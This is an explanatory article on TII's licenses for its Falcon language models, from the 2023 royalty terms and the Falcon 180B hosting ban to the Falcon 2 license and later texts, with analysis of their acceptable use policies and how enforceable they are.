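# The TII Falcon License 2.0 and the later licenses for Falcon models

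## Background: open licenses and TII's Falcon terms of 2023

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, issued the TII Falcon License 2.0 in May 2024 for the second generation of its Falcon large language models. Since May 2023, TII has repeatedly written its own terms for Falcon models, each time by changing parts of a standard open-source license. Much of the wording in the later licenses comes from the two it drafted in 2023.

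TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes its first generation of Falcon models, which came in three main sizes, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest model runs on a good laptop, while the largest typically needs a server with eight data-center graphics processors.

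### What a license on model weights does

A model's weights are its trained parameters. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever the license allows and whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. Anyone with the weights is able to run, copy and alter the model, but the license determines what they may lawfully do with it, such as putting it in a product, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), passing it on or charging for access. These permissions can differ greatly between open-weight models.

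TII has always started from the Apache License 2.0, a widely used software license from January 2004. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* gives the full text. Each contributor grants the user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright license to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the work, and a license to any of the contributor's own patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent license. Anyone who redistributes the work must include a copy of the license, mark the files they changed, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and carry over the contents of any "NOTICE" file. These conditions don't apply to a company that only runs the software in-house. A company can also sell a modified version under different terms. The license gives no right to the licensor's trademarks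 and no warranty.

The Apache License contains no terms about the purpose of use. The Apache Software Foundation confirms in its *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* that it does not distinguish between personal, internal and commercial use of its software.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria that an open-source license must meet. The fifth forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The sixth forbids any restriction on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Its stated aim is to prevent "license traps" that would keep commercial users out. In its answers to common questions, the initiative tells developers that they cannot stop "evil people" from using an open-source program, because freedom for everyone includes them.

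Two more criteria are relevant to Falcon. A license may not require a royalty when someone sells the software as part of a larger package, and the rights must pass to every later recipient without a further license. In the same answers, the Open Source Initiative extends the second point to rule out any restriction that takes an extra step to remove, such as registering or buying another license. A version of Apache 2.0 with an added use restriction or permission step therefore falls outside the definition, however little of the text has changed. The Apache Software Foundation allows such rewriting but insists that the result "is NOT the Apache License, just a new license inspired by ours".

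### Royalties in May 2023, then Apache 2.0

TII's first license for Falcon models was the TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0, dated May 2023. It covered six models, including Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and their instruction-tuned versions (TII, 2023). Research and other non-commercial use was free. Commercial use required a written application to TII, and the license defined it as any use with actual or reasonably expected revenue directly attributable to the model.

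If TII agreed, it set a royalty rate in its reply, with 10% as the default. Each year the user had to report all revenue attributable to the model, "whether directly or indirectly", and pay the percentage on whatever exceeded $1 million. A company with $3 million of such revenue would have owed 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. The user needed TII's permission even if its revenue stayed below $1 million. The news item *Falcon Ascends* described a 10 percent "authorization fee" for applications earning more than $1 million, which could wrongly suggest a charge on the whole sum.

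Besides the royalty, the license set terms for Derivative Works, meaning works based on the model, such as fine-tuned versions. TII also counted any machine learning model trained on Falcon's outputs as a Derivative Work, even if it contained none of Falcon's weights. Non-commercial users who shared a derivative had to use the same unmodified license and supply the derivative's "Source" form, which included the datasets used for fine-tuning. TII exempted its own models from that duty and released them only in "Object" form, meaning the trained weights. Any public statement about a derivative had to include a set sentence crediting TII. The license had no acceptable use policy listing forbidden purposes.

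TII dropped these terms for Falcon 40B, the most important model, within the month. On 31 May 2023 it announced that the model was free of royalties for commercial and research use under plain Apache 2.0. The announcement, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and gives no commercial reason. It names only the 40B model, but Almazrouei and colleagues list the 7B model under Apache 2.0 too.

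The switch to Apache 2.0 removed the fee, the application to TII, the annual accounts, the required credit line and the claim over models trained on Falcon's outputs. Apache 2.0 grants are irrevocable, so TII cannot withdraw those permissions from people who comply with the terms, however it licenses later models.

### The Falcon 180B license

TII released Falcon 180B on 6 September 2023 and went back to a license of its own. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) describes the model as "open access" for research and commercial use, with a license "based upon Apache 2.0". TII's descriptions of that license are inconsistent. TII calls it "permissive" on the download page, *falcon-180B*, but requires users to accept it and the acceptable use policy before downloading the files. Almazrouei and colleagues list it as a "Responsible use license"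 in one place and include it among "permissive open-source licenses" in another.

In the opening note of the license on its terms page, TII (2024) advises users to read the license carefully because it differs from other "open access" licenses, and warns that hosted services may need a separate license.

The September license was more generous to most businesses than the May text. A company could build a paid product on Falcon 180B without asking TII or paying a royalty, and models trained on Falcon's outputs no longer counted as derivatives. TII kept the prescribed credit line and added two restrictions found in neither the royalty license nor Apache 2.0. The first was an acceptable use policy, a separate page of forbidden uses that TII may update and that users must obey in its latest version. It came with a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes on the model or a derivative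 to bind recipients to the same use restrictions. The second was the ban on what the license calls Hosting Use.

Section 9.1 defines Hosting Use as using the model or a derivative "to offer shared instances or managed services" to third parties "in an inference or finetuning API form". An instance is a running copy of the model. Inference means running the model to get answers, and an API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests. A typical host is a cloud company that runs Falcon 180B on its machines and lets many customers query or fine-tune it. The definition expressly includes fine-tuned versions, so a host could not avoid the definition by adapting the model first.

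Section 9.2 exempts applications and integrated end-user products that run the model in the background. The ban therefore does not cover a chatbot or document-search tool built on Falcon 180B, even if thousands of paying customers use it.

Section 9.3 grants no license for uses that still fall within the definition. Anyone who wants to host in this way must apply to TII in writing, at an email address given in the license, with whatever information TII may require. Under section 9.4, a successful applicant becomes a "Hosting User" and works under a separate license from TII. The text sets no criteria or deadline for the decision. It also leaves the price open, since sections 2.2 and 3.2 exclude Hosting Users from the royalty-free grants that everyone else receives. The procedure has the same form as the May procedure for commercial users, but it applies only to hosting.

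The resemblance may explain a drafting mistake. Section 4.1(b) requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 deals with trademarks. In the May license section 8 was the commercial-use clause. The new section on acceptable use pushed the later sections down by one, and probably nobody corrected the cross-reference. The mistake matters little in practice, because section 9 covers derivatives directly and every recipient must get a copy of the license anyway.

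TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* add some worked cases to the clause. The table sets these beside the wording of the license.

| Use of Falcon 180B | Separate permission needed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tools, on owned or leased servers | No | TII's answers |
| A paid application with the model in the background | No | Section 9.2; TII's answers |
| Renting out computing power on which a customer runs its own dedicated copy | No | TII's answers |
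| Selling API access to a shared copy, fine-tuned or not | Yes | Sections 9.1 and 9.3; TII's answers |
| Running a dedicated copy for one customer as a managed API service | Unclear | Section 9.1 names "managed services"; TII's answers restrict only shared instances |
| Free API access to a shared copy, for research | Yes, on the wording | Section 9.1 has no exception for non-commercial hosts |

The clause mattered because the model was so large. According to TII, running Falcon 180B at a reasonable speed takes at least 400 gigabytes of memory. Few individuals or small laboratories have that much, and a shared service is the obvious way to spread the cost. A similar ban on the 7B model would have inconvenienced far fewer people.

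The case in the last row of the table came up in practice. Petals is a non-commercial research project that runs large models across many machines so that people can experiment with them from a laptop. One of its developers, justheuristic, asked TII on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in *The email from the license seems unreachable*, whether the project's programming interface fell under sections 9.1 to 9.4. The developer had tried to apply by email, as the license directs, but messages sent from all the major email services bounced. While it waited for an answer, Petals offered Falcon 180B only in its chatbot application and left out the Python interface for inference and fine-tuning. The question did not arise for Falcon 40B, which was under Apache 2.0. The chatbot fits the exemption in section 9.2 fairly well. The Python interface, which researchers would have wanted, is close to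 the definition in 9.1, and there was no way to get permission for it because TII's email address did not work.

### Reactions to the 2023 text

The criticism that followed concerned the September 2023 version of the Falcon 180B license, which included the hosting clause. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) briefly described commercial use as possible "but very restrictive". That description fits the terms for cloud hosts better than those for companies building applications.

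The fullest analysis came from Alek Tarkowski of the European think tank Open Future. His *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) finds that TII talked about open-sourcing while using terms that break the open-source standard, much as Meta had done with Llama 2 that summer. Tarkowski also objected to the phrase "open access", which normally refers to academic publishing. Either of the two added restrictions takes a license outside the Open Source Definition. Tarkowski saw limits on harmful behavior as a serious attempt to balance sharing against risk, even if some open-source advocates reject them, but he considered the hosting clause more controversial and called it anti-competitive.

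Tarkowski reasoned that most organizations that want to use a large model depend on a handful of cloud companies, so whoever controls hosted access controls much of the model's practical use. He suspected that the ban on unlicensed hosting protected Amazon from rivals rather than restraining it, because TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and Amazon was already offering the model to customers. Open Future concedes that no information about the partnership was public, so this remains a conjecture, though section 9.4 would have allowed such an arrangement. Tarkowski also thought the clause would probably not affect researchers and amateurs, since they could host the model themselves. The Petals episode is evidence against that, at least for researchers without the hardware.

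On Hugging Face, the acceptable use policy worried users more than the hosting terms did. In the first post of the thread *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a user was disappointed by the return to restrictive terms and wondered whether the 40B model's Apache license should carry over. Another user correctly answered that it need not, because Apache 2.0 lets derivatives carry other terms and TII, which created both models, can license each as it likes.

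Another objection in that thread, harder to answer, was that users must also comply with future versions of the policy, so if TII wanted money from a successful business, it could add one line and shut the business down. The commenter thought this "even worse than the first Falcon 40B license". In a second thread, *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 asked whether TII could in effect cancel anyone's license by changing the policy, and speculated that royalties might return once people relied on the model. Someone replied that the license was simply a "custom proprietary EULA", the kind of end-user license agreement that comes with commercial software.

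The text supports part of this fear. Section 5.3 lets TII update the policy without any limit on the changes, and users must watch the web page for them. The copyright grant is "irrevocable", but it is subject to the license terms, which require compliance with the current policy. A direct return of royalties is less plausible, because section 2.2 makes the license free for everyone except Hosting Users and a policy update does not alter that section. TII would have to forbid a use and then sell permission for it, and none of the users pointed to a case of this. Whether the terms were worse than those of May depends on which risk a business minds more. TII could refuse a commercial user at the outset or name a higher rate under the royalty license, while the 180B license let the same user start freely but allowed TII to change the rules afterwards.

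## The May 2024 license for Falcon 2

Eight months after Falcon 180B, TII released a much smaller model under a shorter license with no hosting ban. On 14 May 2024, TII's press release *Falcon 2* (2024) introduced Falcon 2 11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and Falcon 2 11B VLM, a version that can also turn images into text. The license covers both models.

### The name and the license file

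TII uses two names for this license. TII announced it as the "TII Falcon License 2.0" in *Meet Falcon 2*, and the same name appears in *Falcon2-11B*, TII's model card on the download page, and in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement, *Technology Innovation Institute launches new versions of open source AI model*. But the license text on TII's terms page is titled "Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0", as is the copy that comes with Ollama's *falcon2:11b*, a package for running the model on a personal computer. The "2.0" may refer to the second Falcon generation, or it may mark a successor to the royalty license of May 2023, which was also a version 1.0. It is unrelated to the "2.0" in Apache 2.0.

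For months the model's files on Hugging Face did not include the license text. On 13 May 2024 a TII developer added a license file, recorded in TII's *Create LICENSE.txt*, that contained only a link to TII's staging server, a test site for checking pages before they are published. The policy file, TII's *ACCEPTABLE_USE_POLICY.txt*, held a similar link. Eight months later the file listing, TII's *falcon-11B*, still showed a license file of 67 bytes, the length of that one line. The listing also gave the license type as "unknown", so sorting models by license on the site would not have shown users the terms.

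LoneStriker republished Falcon 2 in another file format as *falcon-11B-GGUF* and copied TII's license file unchanged, including its link to a test server. Section 4.1 requires anyone who redistributes the model to give recipients a copy of the license. A link to a test server hardly meets that requirement, but TII's own repository provided nothing better. The license also defines the acceptable use policy as the latest version on TII's main Falcon website, so users who monitored the linked policy page were checking the wrong address.

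### Changes from the Falcon 180B license

The May 2024 text is essentially the Falcon 180B license without its hosting provisions. TII deleted section 9, which had barred companies from offering the model as a shared service without a separate license, and the three definitions about hosting. It also deleted the duty to pass the hosting limits on to recipients, along with the mistaken cross-reference to the trademark section. It removed the exception for hosts in the royalty-free grants of sections 2.2 and 3.2, so the copyright and patent licenses are now free for every user. It cut two sentences from the introductory note, where it had told users to read carefully because the license was unusual and had warned that hosted services might need separate permission.

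TII gave no reason for dropping the hosting ban, but the model's size was probably a major one. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a design meant to fit on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, a small fraction of what Falcon 180B needs. Many companies can host such a model themselves, so exclusive control over hosting would have been worth little. The Abu Dhabi Media Office also expected the smaller models to bring TII "greater market adoption", which the ban would have hindered.

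The one addition is section 4.2, which TII took almost word for word from Apache 2.0. It lets users add their own copyright statement to their modifications and offer the modifications, or a whole Derivative Work, on "additional or different license terms". The 180B license allowed users to sublicense and distribute derivatives but left it unclear how far their terms could differ from TII's. Under the 2024 text, a company can clearly sell a fine-tuned model under a commercial license, charge for each user and forbid customers to pass it on. TII's only change to Apache's wording was to add "Subject to Section 6" at the start, so that a user's own terms cannot override the credit line requirement.

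### What still differs from Apache 2.0

The table sets the main terms of the three texts side by side.

| Term | Apache 2.0 | Falcon 180B (September 2023) | Falcon 2 11B (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling API access to a shared copy | Allowed | Only under a separate license from TII | Allowed |
| Own terms for modified versions | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed, subject to the credit line |
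| Forbidden uses | None | Acceptable use policy | Same policy |
| Duty to pass use restrictions on | None | Yes | Yes |
| Set credit line in public statements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licensor can change the rules later | No | Yes, through the policy | Yes, through the policy |
| Clause ending the copyright license for misuse | None | None | None |
| Governing law | Not named | Not named | Not named |

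Section 6 of the Falcon 2 license requires any public statement about a Derivative Work to prominently include a sentence with the work's name, followed by "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". This applies even to short formats such as social media posts. A user can ask TII for a reasonably adjusted version, and TII may not unreasonably refuse or delay it. Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute software to keep existing notices, but it does not require attribution in their advertising.

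The license requires developers to include a sentence about TII in every press release. This fits awkwardly with the announcement, in which TII promised "unrestricted access, without any limitations on usage of name at implementation". TII may have meant only that developers can call their products whatever they like, which is correct, since the license does not dictate the name of a derivative. But a developer who relied on the announcement alone would not expect the press release requirement.

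Section 5.1 of the Falcon 2 license also applies the acceptable use policy to companies that run the model only on their own machines, on which Apache 2.0 places almost no conditions. Such a company must obey the policy "at all times" and make sure that everyone who uses the model for it or on its behalf does too, including staff and contractors who never see the license.

### The acceptable use policy

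TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) is four items long. Users agree not to use the model or a derivative:

1. in any way that violates applicable law or regulation, from local to international;
2. to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings" by any means, or to try to do so;
3. to produce or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others"; or
4. to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

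The policy's wording is identical to that of the Falcon 180B policy except for the names of the model and license. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven AI licenses that restrict use, including Falcon's, and sorts them into 22 kinds of restriction. It judges Falcon's license one of the more permissive, with fewer clauses. The comparison predates Falcon 2 but applies equally to the 2024 policy because the restrictions are the same. Most of the licenses in the sample restrict uses that invade privacy, and some restrict medical or military uses. TII's policy names none of these, although its first item covers any use the law already forbids.

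The model card has a broader list under "Out-of-Scope Use", including production use without an adequate risk assessment and anything "which may be considered irresponsible or harmful". These are recommendations, because the license binds users to the page that TII designates as its acceptable use policy, which is not the model card.

Section 5.2 extends the policy to the model's outputs. Users may not use an output, "directly or indirectly", to create other works for a purpose that conflicts with the policy. For example, a political campaign that had Falcon 2 invent damaging quotations could not avoid the policy by arguing that the leaflet it printed them in was a separate work. The clause binds only people who have agreed to the license, so it does not bind someone who republishes a Falcon-written text they found online without having agreed to it.

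The flow-down clause, section 4.1(a), requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions "as enforceable provisions" in any agreement governing its use or distribution. The wording closely resembles that of the OpenRAIL-M license from BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) points out that the earlier clause requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and leaves open who may enforce them. He imagines a company improving BigScience's model and a stranger using the improved version to harass him online. He cannot tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company would have to, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

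Falcon 2 users face the same uncertainty. A company clearly breaks section 4.1(a) if it leaves the restrictions out of its contracts, but probably doesn't if it includes them and then ignores complaints about a customer. Section 5.1 adds little because it covers people who use the model "for you or on your behalf", and a customer normally uses it for its own purposes.

TII also kept section 5.3, which lets it update the policy. The clause requires no notice, sets no transition period and does not let a business stay with the version it started under. This complicates the flow-down duty. If a company copies the four prohibitions into its customer contracts, those contracts go out of date as soon as TII adds a fifth. If the contracts refer to "the latest version" instead, customers face the same risk of unannounced changes as the company. TII has not changed the four prohibitions since 2023,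 so the risk remains theoretical, but a business planning to depend on the model for years would have to consider it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a consumer magazine uses Falcon 2 to draft a truthful review of a vacuum cleaner. The review reports that the motor burned out in two tests and tells readers not to buy the machine. The ban on false information does not apply. In most legal systems "defame" does not apply either, because defamation usually requires a false statement. "Disparage" is less clear. In ordinary English, a truthful review can disparage a product, and TII neither defines the word nor makes an exception for truth, opinion or criticism.

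The magazine still has the better argument. The ban protects "others", which suggests people and perhaps companies, but not appliances. The words "or otherwise harass" also imply that the drafters saw disparagement as a form of harassment, and one honest review does not harass a manufacturer. A site that generated hundreds of contemptuous posts about a named shop owner would be much closer to violating the ban, even if each post were accurate. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes the same phrase from the earlier license for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

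The second prohibition causes more trouble because, read literally, it covers lawful uses of the model that harm or exploit animals. It would prohibit an assistant built on Falcon 2 from giving grain farmers lawful advice on how to poison rats, and a dairy that uses the model to raise milk yields could be "exploiting" its cows. The standard version of this clause in the comparison by McDuff and colleagues protects only minors, but TII's version adds "and/or living beings". TII is very unlikely to have wanted to ban pest control and dairy farming. A court would probably limit the phrase to people, or perhaps to people and cruelty to animals, but nothing in the text indicates which limit applies. The prohibition is also broad enough to cover a system designed to injure people, although the policy has no clause on weapons.

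### Remedies for misuse

The license has no clause that ends a user's rights for breaking the policy. Its only termination clause, taken from Apache 2.0, covers patent lawsuits. The patent grant is irrevocable "except as stated in this section", while the copyright grant is irrevocable with no such exception. A user who broke the policy and then stopped could reasonably argue that the copyright license still stands.

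The license also doesn't name a governing law or a court. By contrast, TII's conditions for its Falcon mobile app, in force since November 2025, specify the law and courts of the United Arab Emirates and let TII suspend users it believes have broken the rules. Apache 2.0 lacks both provisions too, but it has no list of forbidden uses to enforce. TII added such a list to the Falcon 2 license without adding any means of enforcing it.

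That leaves TII with two main legal routes, copyright and breach of contract, and copyright would be the stronger. The grant is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, so TII could argue that anyone who violates the policy infringes its copyright by copying the model without permission. The user would answer that section 5 is a promise rather than a condition of the grant, which would leave TII with only a contract claim. Damages would then be hard to prove, because TII gives the model away and loses no fee when someone misuses it, and the person harmed is usually a third party. A court order to stop the misuse would be more useful to TII than damages.

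Both routes may fail because TII may have no copyright in the weights to license. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that model weights are probably not protected by copyright, at least under US law, because they could count as purely functional. TII could try to rely on contract law instead, but some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright leaves free. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. This is a particular problem for Falcon 2, because someone who received the weights from a third party with only a link to a test server could plausibly deny having accepted anything. Henderson and Lemley do expect bans on harmful use to fare better than bans on building competing models, and all four of TII's prohibitions are bans on harmful use.

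Practice supports their doubts. When they wrote in 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use, even though people regularly used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent. Developers had only suspended accounts. TII cannot cut off someone who has downloaded Falcon 2 in this way, because the model runs on the user's machine. Public authorities have been more active, and the San Francisco City Attorney has sued website operators over such images. That kind of case rests on public law, so it would work equally well if the model were under plain Apache 2.0.

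The policy still has some use. Mitchell notes that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and have something to lose. A bank or a listed company will follow the policy because its lawyers insist on it, whatever a court might eventually decide. But the license gives TII little recourse against an anonymous harasser, who won't follow the policy.

### Example: selling a fine-tuned model through an API

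A firm might fine-tune a Falcon model on insurance claims and sell insurers access to it through an API. All customers would send their requests to the same copy on the firm's servers.

With Falcon 180B, this is Hosting Use even though the model is fine-tuned. The firm has no license for it and must apply to TII, which can refuse or set a price. The firm could avoid applying by selling a finished claims-handling program that runs the model in the background, but that would be a different product.

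The firm can start using Falcon 2 11B at once. It owes TII no royalty, needs no permission and doesn't have to disclose its fine-tuning data. It must follow the acceptable use policy itself and put TII's credit sentence in its public statements about the model, including the product page and the launch announcement.

It is less certain whether the firm must also bind the insurers to the policy. The flow-down clause is one of the conditions for distributing copies, and the firm sends its customers only answers, never the weights. TII does not define "distribute". The OpenRAIL-M text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licenses, counts API access as distribution. BigCode, in its guidance for a related license, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, tells developers to put the use restrictions in the terms of an API-based product. The Falcon 2 firm can argue that it distributes nothing. TII could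 reply that the clause covers agreements about "use" as well as distribution, and that a firm that knowingly answers a harasser's requests is itself using the model to harass.

The sensible course is still to put the policy in the customer terms, with a right to suspend accounts. This adds a paragraph to the terms and gives the firm a practical way to stop misuse that TII lacks, which is to stop answering requests.

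If the firm later supplies the fine-tuned model to run on an insurer's own servers, it will certainly be distributing a Derivative Work. It must supply a copy of the license, mark the files it changed, keep the required notices and include the use restrictions in the contract. Under Section 4.2, the firm may charge for the copy of the model and forbid the insurer to resell it.

The firm's position depends on TII not changing its acceptable use policy. The license itself does not rule out a ban on shared hosting, and as section 5.3 is worded, TII could bring one back by adding it to the policy page. Such a ban would contradict TII's public promises about Falcon 2, and a court might refuse to let TII use the policy to take back rights that the license grants irrevocably.

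## The licenses for Falcon Mamba, Falcon 3, Falcon-H1 and later models

In August 2024, three months after Falcon 2, TII reissued the same terms for Falcon Mamba 7B as the "Falcon Mamba 7B TII License Version 1.0". Falcon Mamba 7B is a different kind of language model, called a state space model. According to TII's Falcon website, this design can generate very long texts without extra memory.

In the Falcon Mamba license, TII changed almost nothing except the model's name. All eleven sections repeat the May 2024 terms, so a company can sell API access to Falcon Mamba under the same conditions as for Falcon 2.

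The definition of the model became looser. The May text defines "Falcon 2 11B" as TII's 11-billion-parameter models, with or without image input. The August text defines "Falcon Mamba 7B" as "TII's Falcon large language models" first released under this license, without specifying a size or design. Read literally, that covers any other Falcon language model TII released under the same text. This was probably an accident, although TII adopted a similar approach on purpose four months later. It doesn't change anyone's rights, because the license uses the term only to explain that the first release consists of trained weights.

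### The December 2024 license

TII wrote its next license for Falcon 3, a family of models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The license is called the "TII Falcon License" and has no version number. It applies to each "Relevant Model" rather than to a named model. A Relevant Model is any artificial intelligence model to which TII has applied the license by a copyright notice. The definition is not limited to Falcon models or to language models, so TII can use the same text for a speech recognizer or an image model.

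An appendix gives the wording of the notice, which names the year and the copyright owner and refers to the "TII Falcon License". The card for TII's *Falcon3-10B-Instruct* has a different label, "falcon-llm-license", with a link to TII's terms page. On a strict reading, a label and a link may not be enough to make something a Relevant Model. This matters little in practice, since a user who argued that the license did not apply would also be arguing that it gave them no permission to copy the model.

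The missing version number could cause more trouble, because if TII revises the text on its website, only the date at the top will distinguish the old license from the new one. The copyright grant is irrevocable, so users should be able to rely on the text that came with their download, but they may have to prove which text that was. Saving a dated copy of the license with the weights would help them do so.

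TII also changed the credit line. Public statements about a Derivative Work must now describe it as built using "artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute", rather than "Falcon LLM technology" as in the earlier licenses. TII gave no reason, but the old wording would be wrong for models that aren't language models. The public also learns less from the new wording, because a product's makers can comply without revealing which TII model they used. The other terms match those of May 2024.

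When the chip maker NVIDIA put *falcon3-7b-instruct* on its trial service, its notice used the new sentence prescribed by TII to describe "The NVIDIA-optimized Falcon3-7B-Instruct". NVIDIA's trial terms govern the service, its Community Model License governs the model, and the notice links to TII's license under "Additional Information". NVIDIA restricts the model to research and development, although TII allows commercial use. Section 4.2 permits a company to put its own terms on a modified version. Under the Falcon 180B license, NVIDIA would have needed separate permission to offer a shared API.

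It is less clear whether the notice satisfies the flow-down clause, which may not apply to API access. A link headed "Additional Information" does not obviously bind anyone, so NVIDIA's own agreements determine whether its customers must obey TII's policy.

### Which license each model carries

A model's license often has different names in the press, on the model card and in the legal text. Middle East AI News' *TII launches Falcon's first SSLM* calls Falcon Mamba's license the "TII Falcon License 2.0". The metadata of TII's *falcon-mamba-7b*, which Hugging Face uses to sort models, lists it as "falcon-mamba-7b-license" and links to a terms page for that model alone. The card for the instruction-tuned version, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *falcon-mamba-7b-instruct*, uses "TII Falcon-Mamba License 2.0".

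Falcon-H1 followed in May 2025. Its models combine the Mamba design with the transformer, the standard design for language models. The card for TII's *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* lists the "Falcon-LLM License", while Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported a release under the "TII Falcon License". The December 2024 text uses the name "TII Falcon License", so it is probably the license for Falcon-H1.

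A launch statement in Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* wrongly put all Falcon models under the TII Falcon License. Falcon 40B was under Apache 2.0, Falcon 180B still had its own license with the hosting ban, and Falcon Arabic, announced at the same time, was not yet available for download. The statement is therefore poor evidence for the license of any particular model, including later ones.

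TII released Falcon H1R 7B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, in 2026. Aletihad (2026) called its license the "Falcon TII License", and The Decoder called it the "Falcon LLM license". Both names probably refer to the December 2024 text, since no other current TII license is general enough to cover the model.

| Model | Release | Stated license name | Linked or likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
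| Falcon Mamba 7B | August 2024 | "falcon-mamba-7b-license"; "TII Falcon-Mamba License 2.0" | Links to the Falcon Mamba license |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | "falcon-llm-license"; "TII Falcon-LLM License 2.0" | Links to TII's general terms page, which includes the December 2024 license |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | "Falcon-LLM License"; "TII Falcon License" | Probably the December 2024 license |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed; no download at launch |
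| Falcon-H1-Arabic | January 2026 | None in the announcement | Not confirmed |
| Falcon H1R 7B | 2026 | "Falcon TII License"; "Falcon LLM license" | Probably the December 2024 license |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | None in the launch report | Not confirmed |
| Falcon ASR | October 2026 | None in the launch report | Not confirmed |
| Falcon OCR Arabic | October 2026 | None in the launch report | Not confirmed |

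The licensing of the Arabic models is the least certain. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents models with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters and suggests uses from phone assistants to legal analysis, but does not name a license. TII's product page, *Falcon-H1-Arabic*, calls the model a leading "open-source AI model". This does not show which license applies, because TII uses the same term for models under its own restrictive licenses.

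TII introduced Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, and Falcon ASR, a speech-to-text model, in Hugging Face posts dated 6 and 7 October 2026 (Alsuwaidi, *Falcon-Emirati*, 2026; Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, *Introducing Falcon ASR*, 2026). Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report of the launch, adds a third model, Falcon OCR Arabic, which reads text in images. The report names no license for any of the three. TII gives no download terms on its main Falcon site for these models or for three other recent ones, Falcon-E, H1-Tiny-R and Falcon Perception.

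The license of a TII model can't be inferred from the license of the model it was built on. According to Al Bayan, TII built Falcon-Emirati on Falcon-H1-Arabic, which uses the Falcon-H1 design. An outside developer who fine-tuned Falcon-H1 would have to pass on TII's use restrictions, but TII can license its own work however it likes. A company that wants to build on one of these models should look for a license in the files it downloads, and ask TII if there is none.

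### Apache 2.0 labels

Falcon 40B is the only model that TII lists on the site under plain Apache 2.0. Two later models, *falcon-mamba-7b* and *Falcon3-7B-Instruct*, started with identical 31-byte model cards containing only the license label "apache-2.0". TII later replaced both labels with those of its own licenses.

The files were probably placeholders that TII's developers created while setting up the pages. Someone who wanted to use either model without being bound by the acceptable use policy would have to show that TII was offering the weights to the public while the Apache label was in place, and a file with no description of the model is weak evidence of that.

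### Similar names for different texts

The license name on the Falcon-H1 card, "Falcon-LLM License", is the most misleading because it is nearly identical to "TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0", the name of the May 2023 license with the 10% royalty. A lawyer who searches for the name on the card could find the older license and conclude that a successful product would owe TII a share of its revenue, especially since TII warns commercial users about royalty payments in that license's opening note.

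The older text almost certainly does not apply, since it covered a fixed list of 2023 models. Falcon 3 has the same "falcon-llm-license" label, which links to a terms page that does not contain the royalty license. TII's launch statement for Falcon-H1 also used the exact name from the December 2024 text. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a database on the openness of AI models, repeats the ambiguous name.

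A reader who follows the link still has to work out which license covers Falcon 3, because TII's general terms page has four, for Falcon 2, Falcon 180B, Falcon Mamba and the Relevant Models. The last is headed only "December 2024", and its name appears in the appendix. The reader has to identify it as the Falcon 3 license by elimination, because the other three name other models. Someone who stopped at the 180B license would wrongly believe that Falcon 3 has a hosting ban.

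The number "2.0" does not reliably identify a license either. TII announced the May 2024 license as the "TII Falcon License 2.0", used "2.0" again on the Falcon Mamba card, and put "TII Falcon-LLM License 2.0" on the card for *Falcon3-10B-Base* (2024). These are three different texts, two headed "Version 1.0" and the third unnumbered. Confusing them does little harm because their terms are so similar. The most likely mistake is publishing the wrong credit sentence.

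### Several policies, one "latest version"

Every license since Falcon 180B defines the acceptable use policy as the latest version on TII's Falcon website, but the website has several policies. One page contains four, one for each license. Another page covers only Falcon Mamba. A third repeats the December 2024 policy under the heading "TII Falcon 3 License", a title that the license itself does not use. A general policy address still shows only the September 2023 policy for Falcon 180B.

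The four prohibitions are identical on every page, so for now a user who reads the wrong page still learns the right rules.

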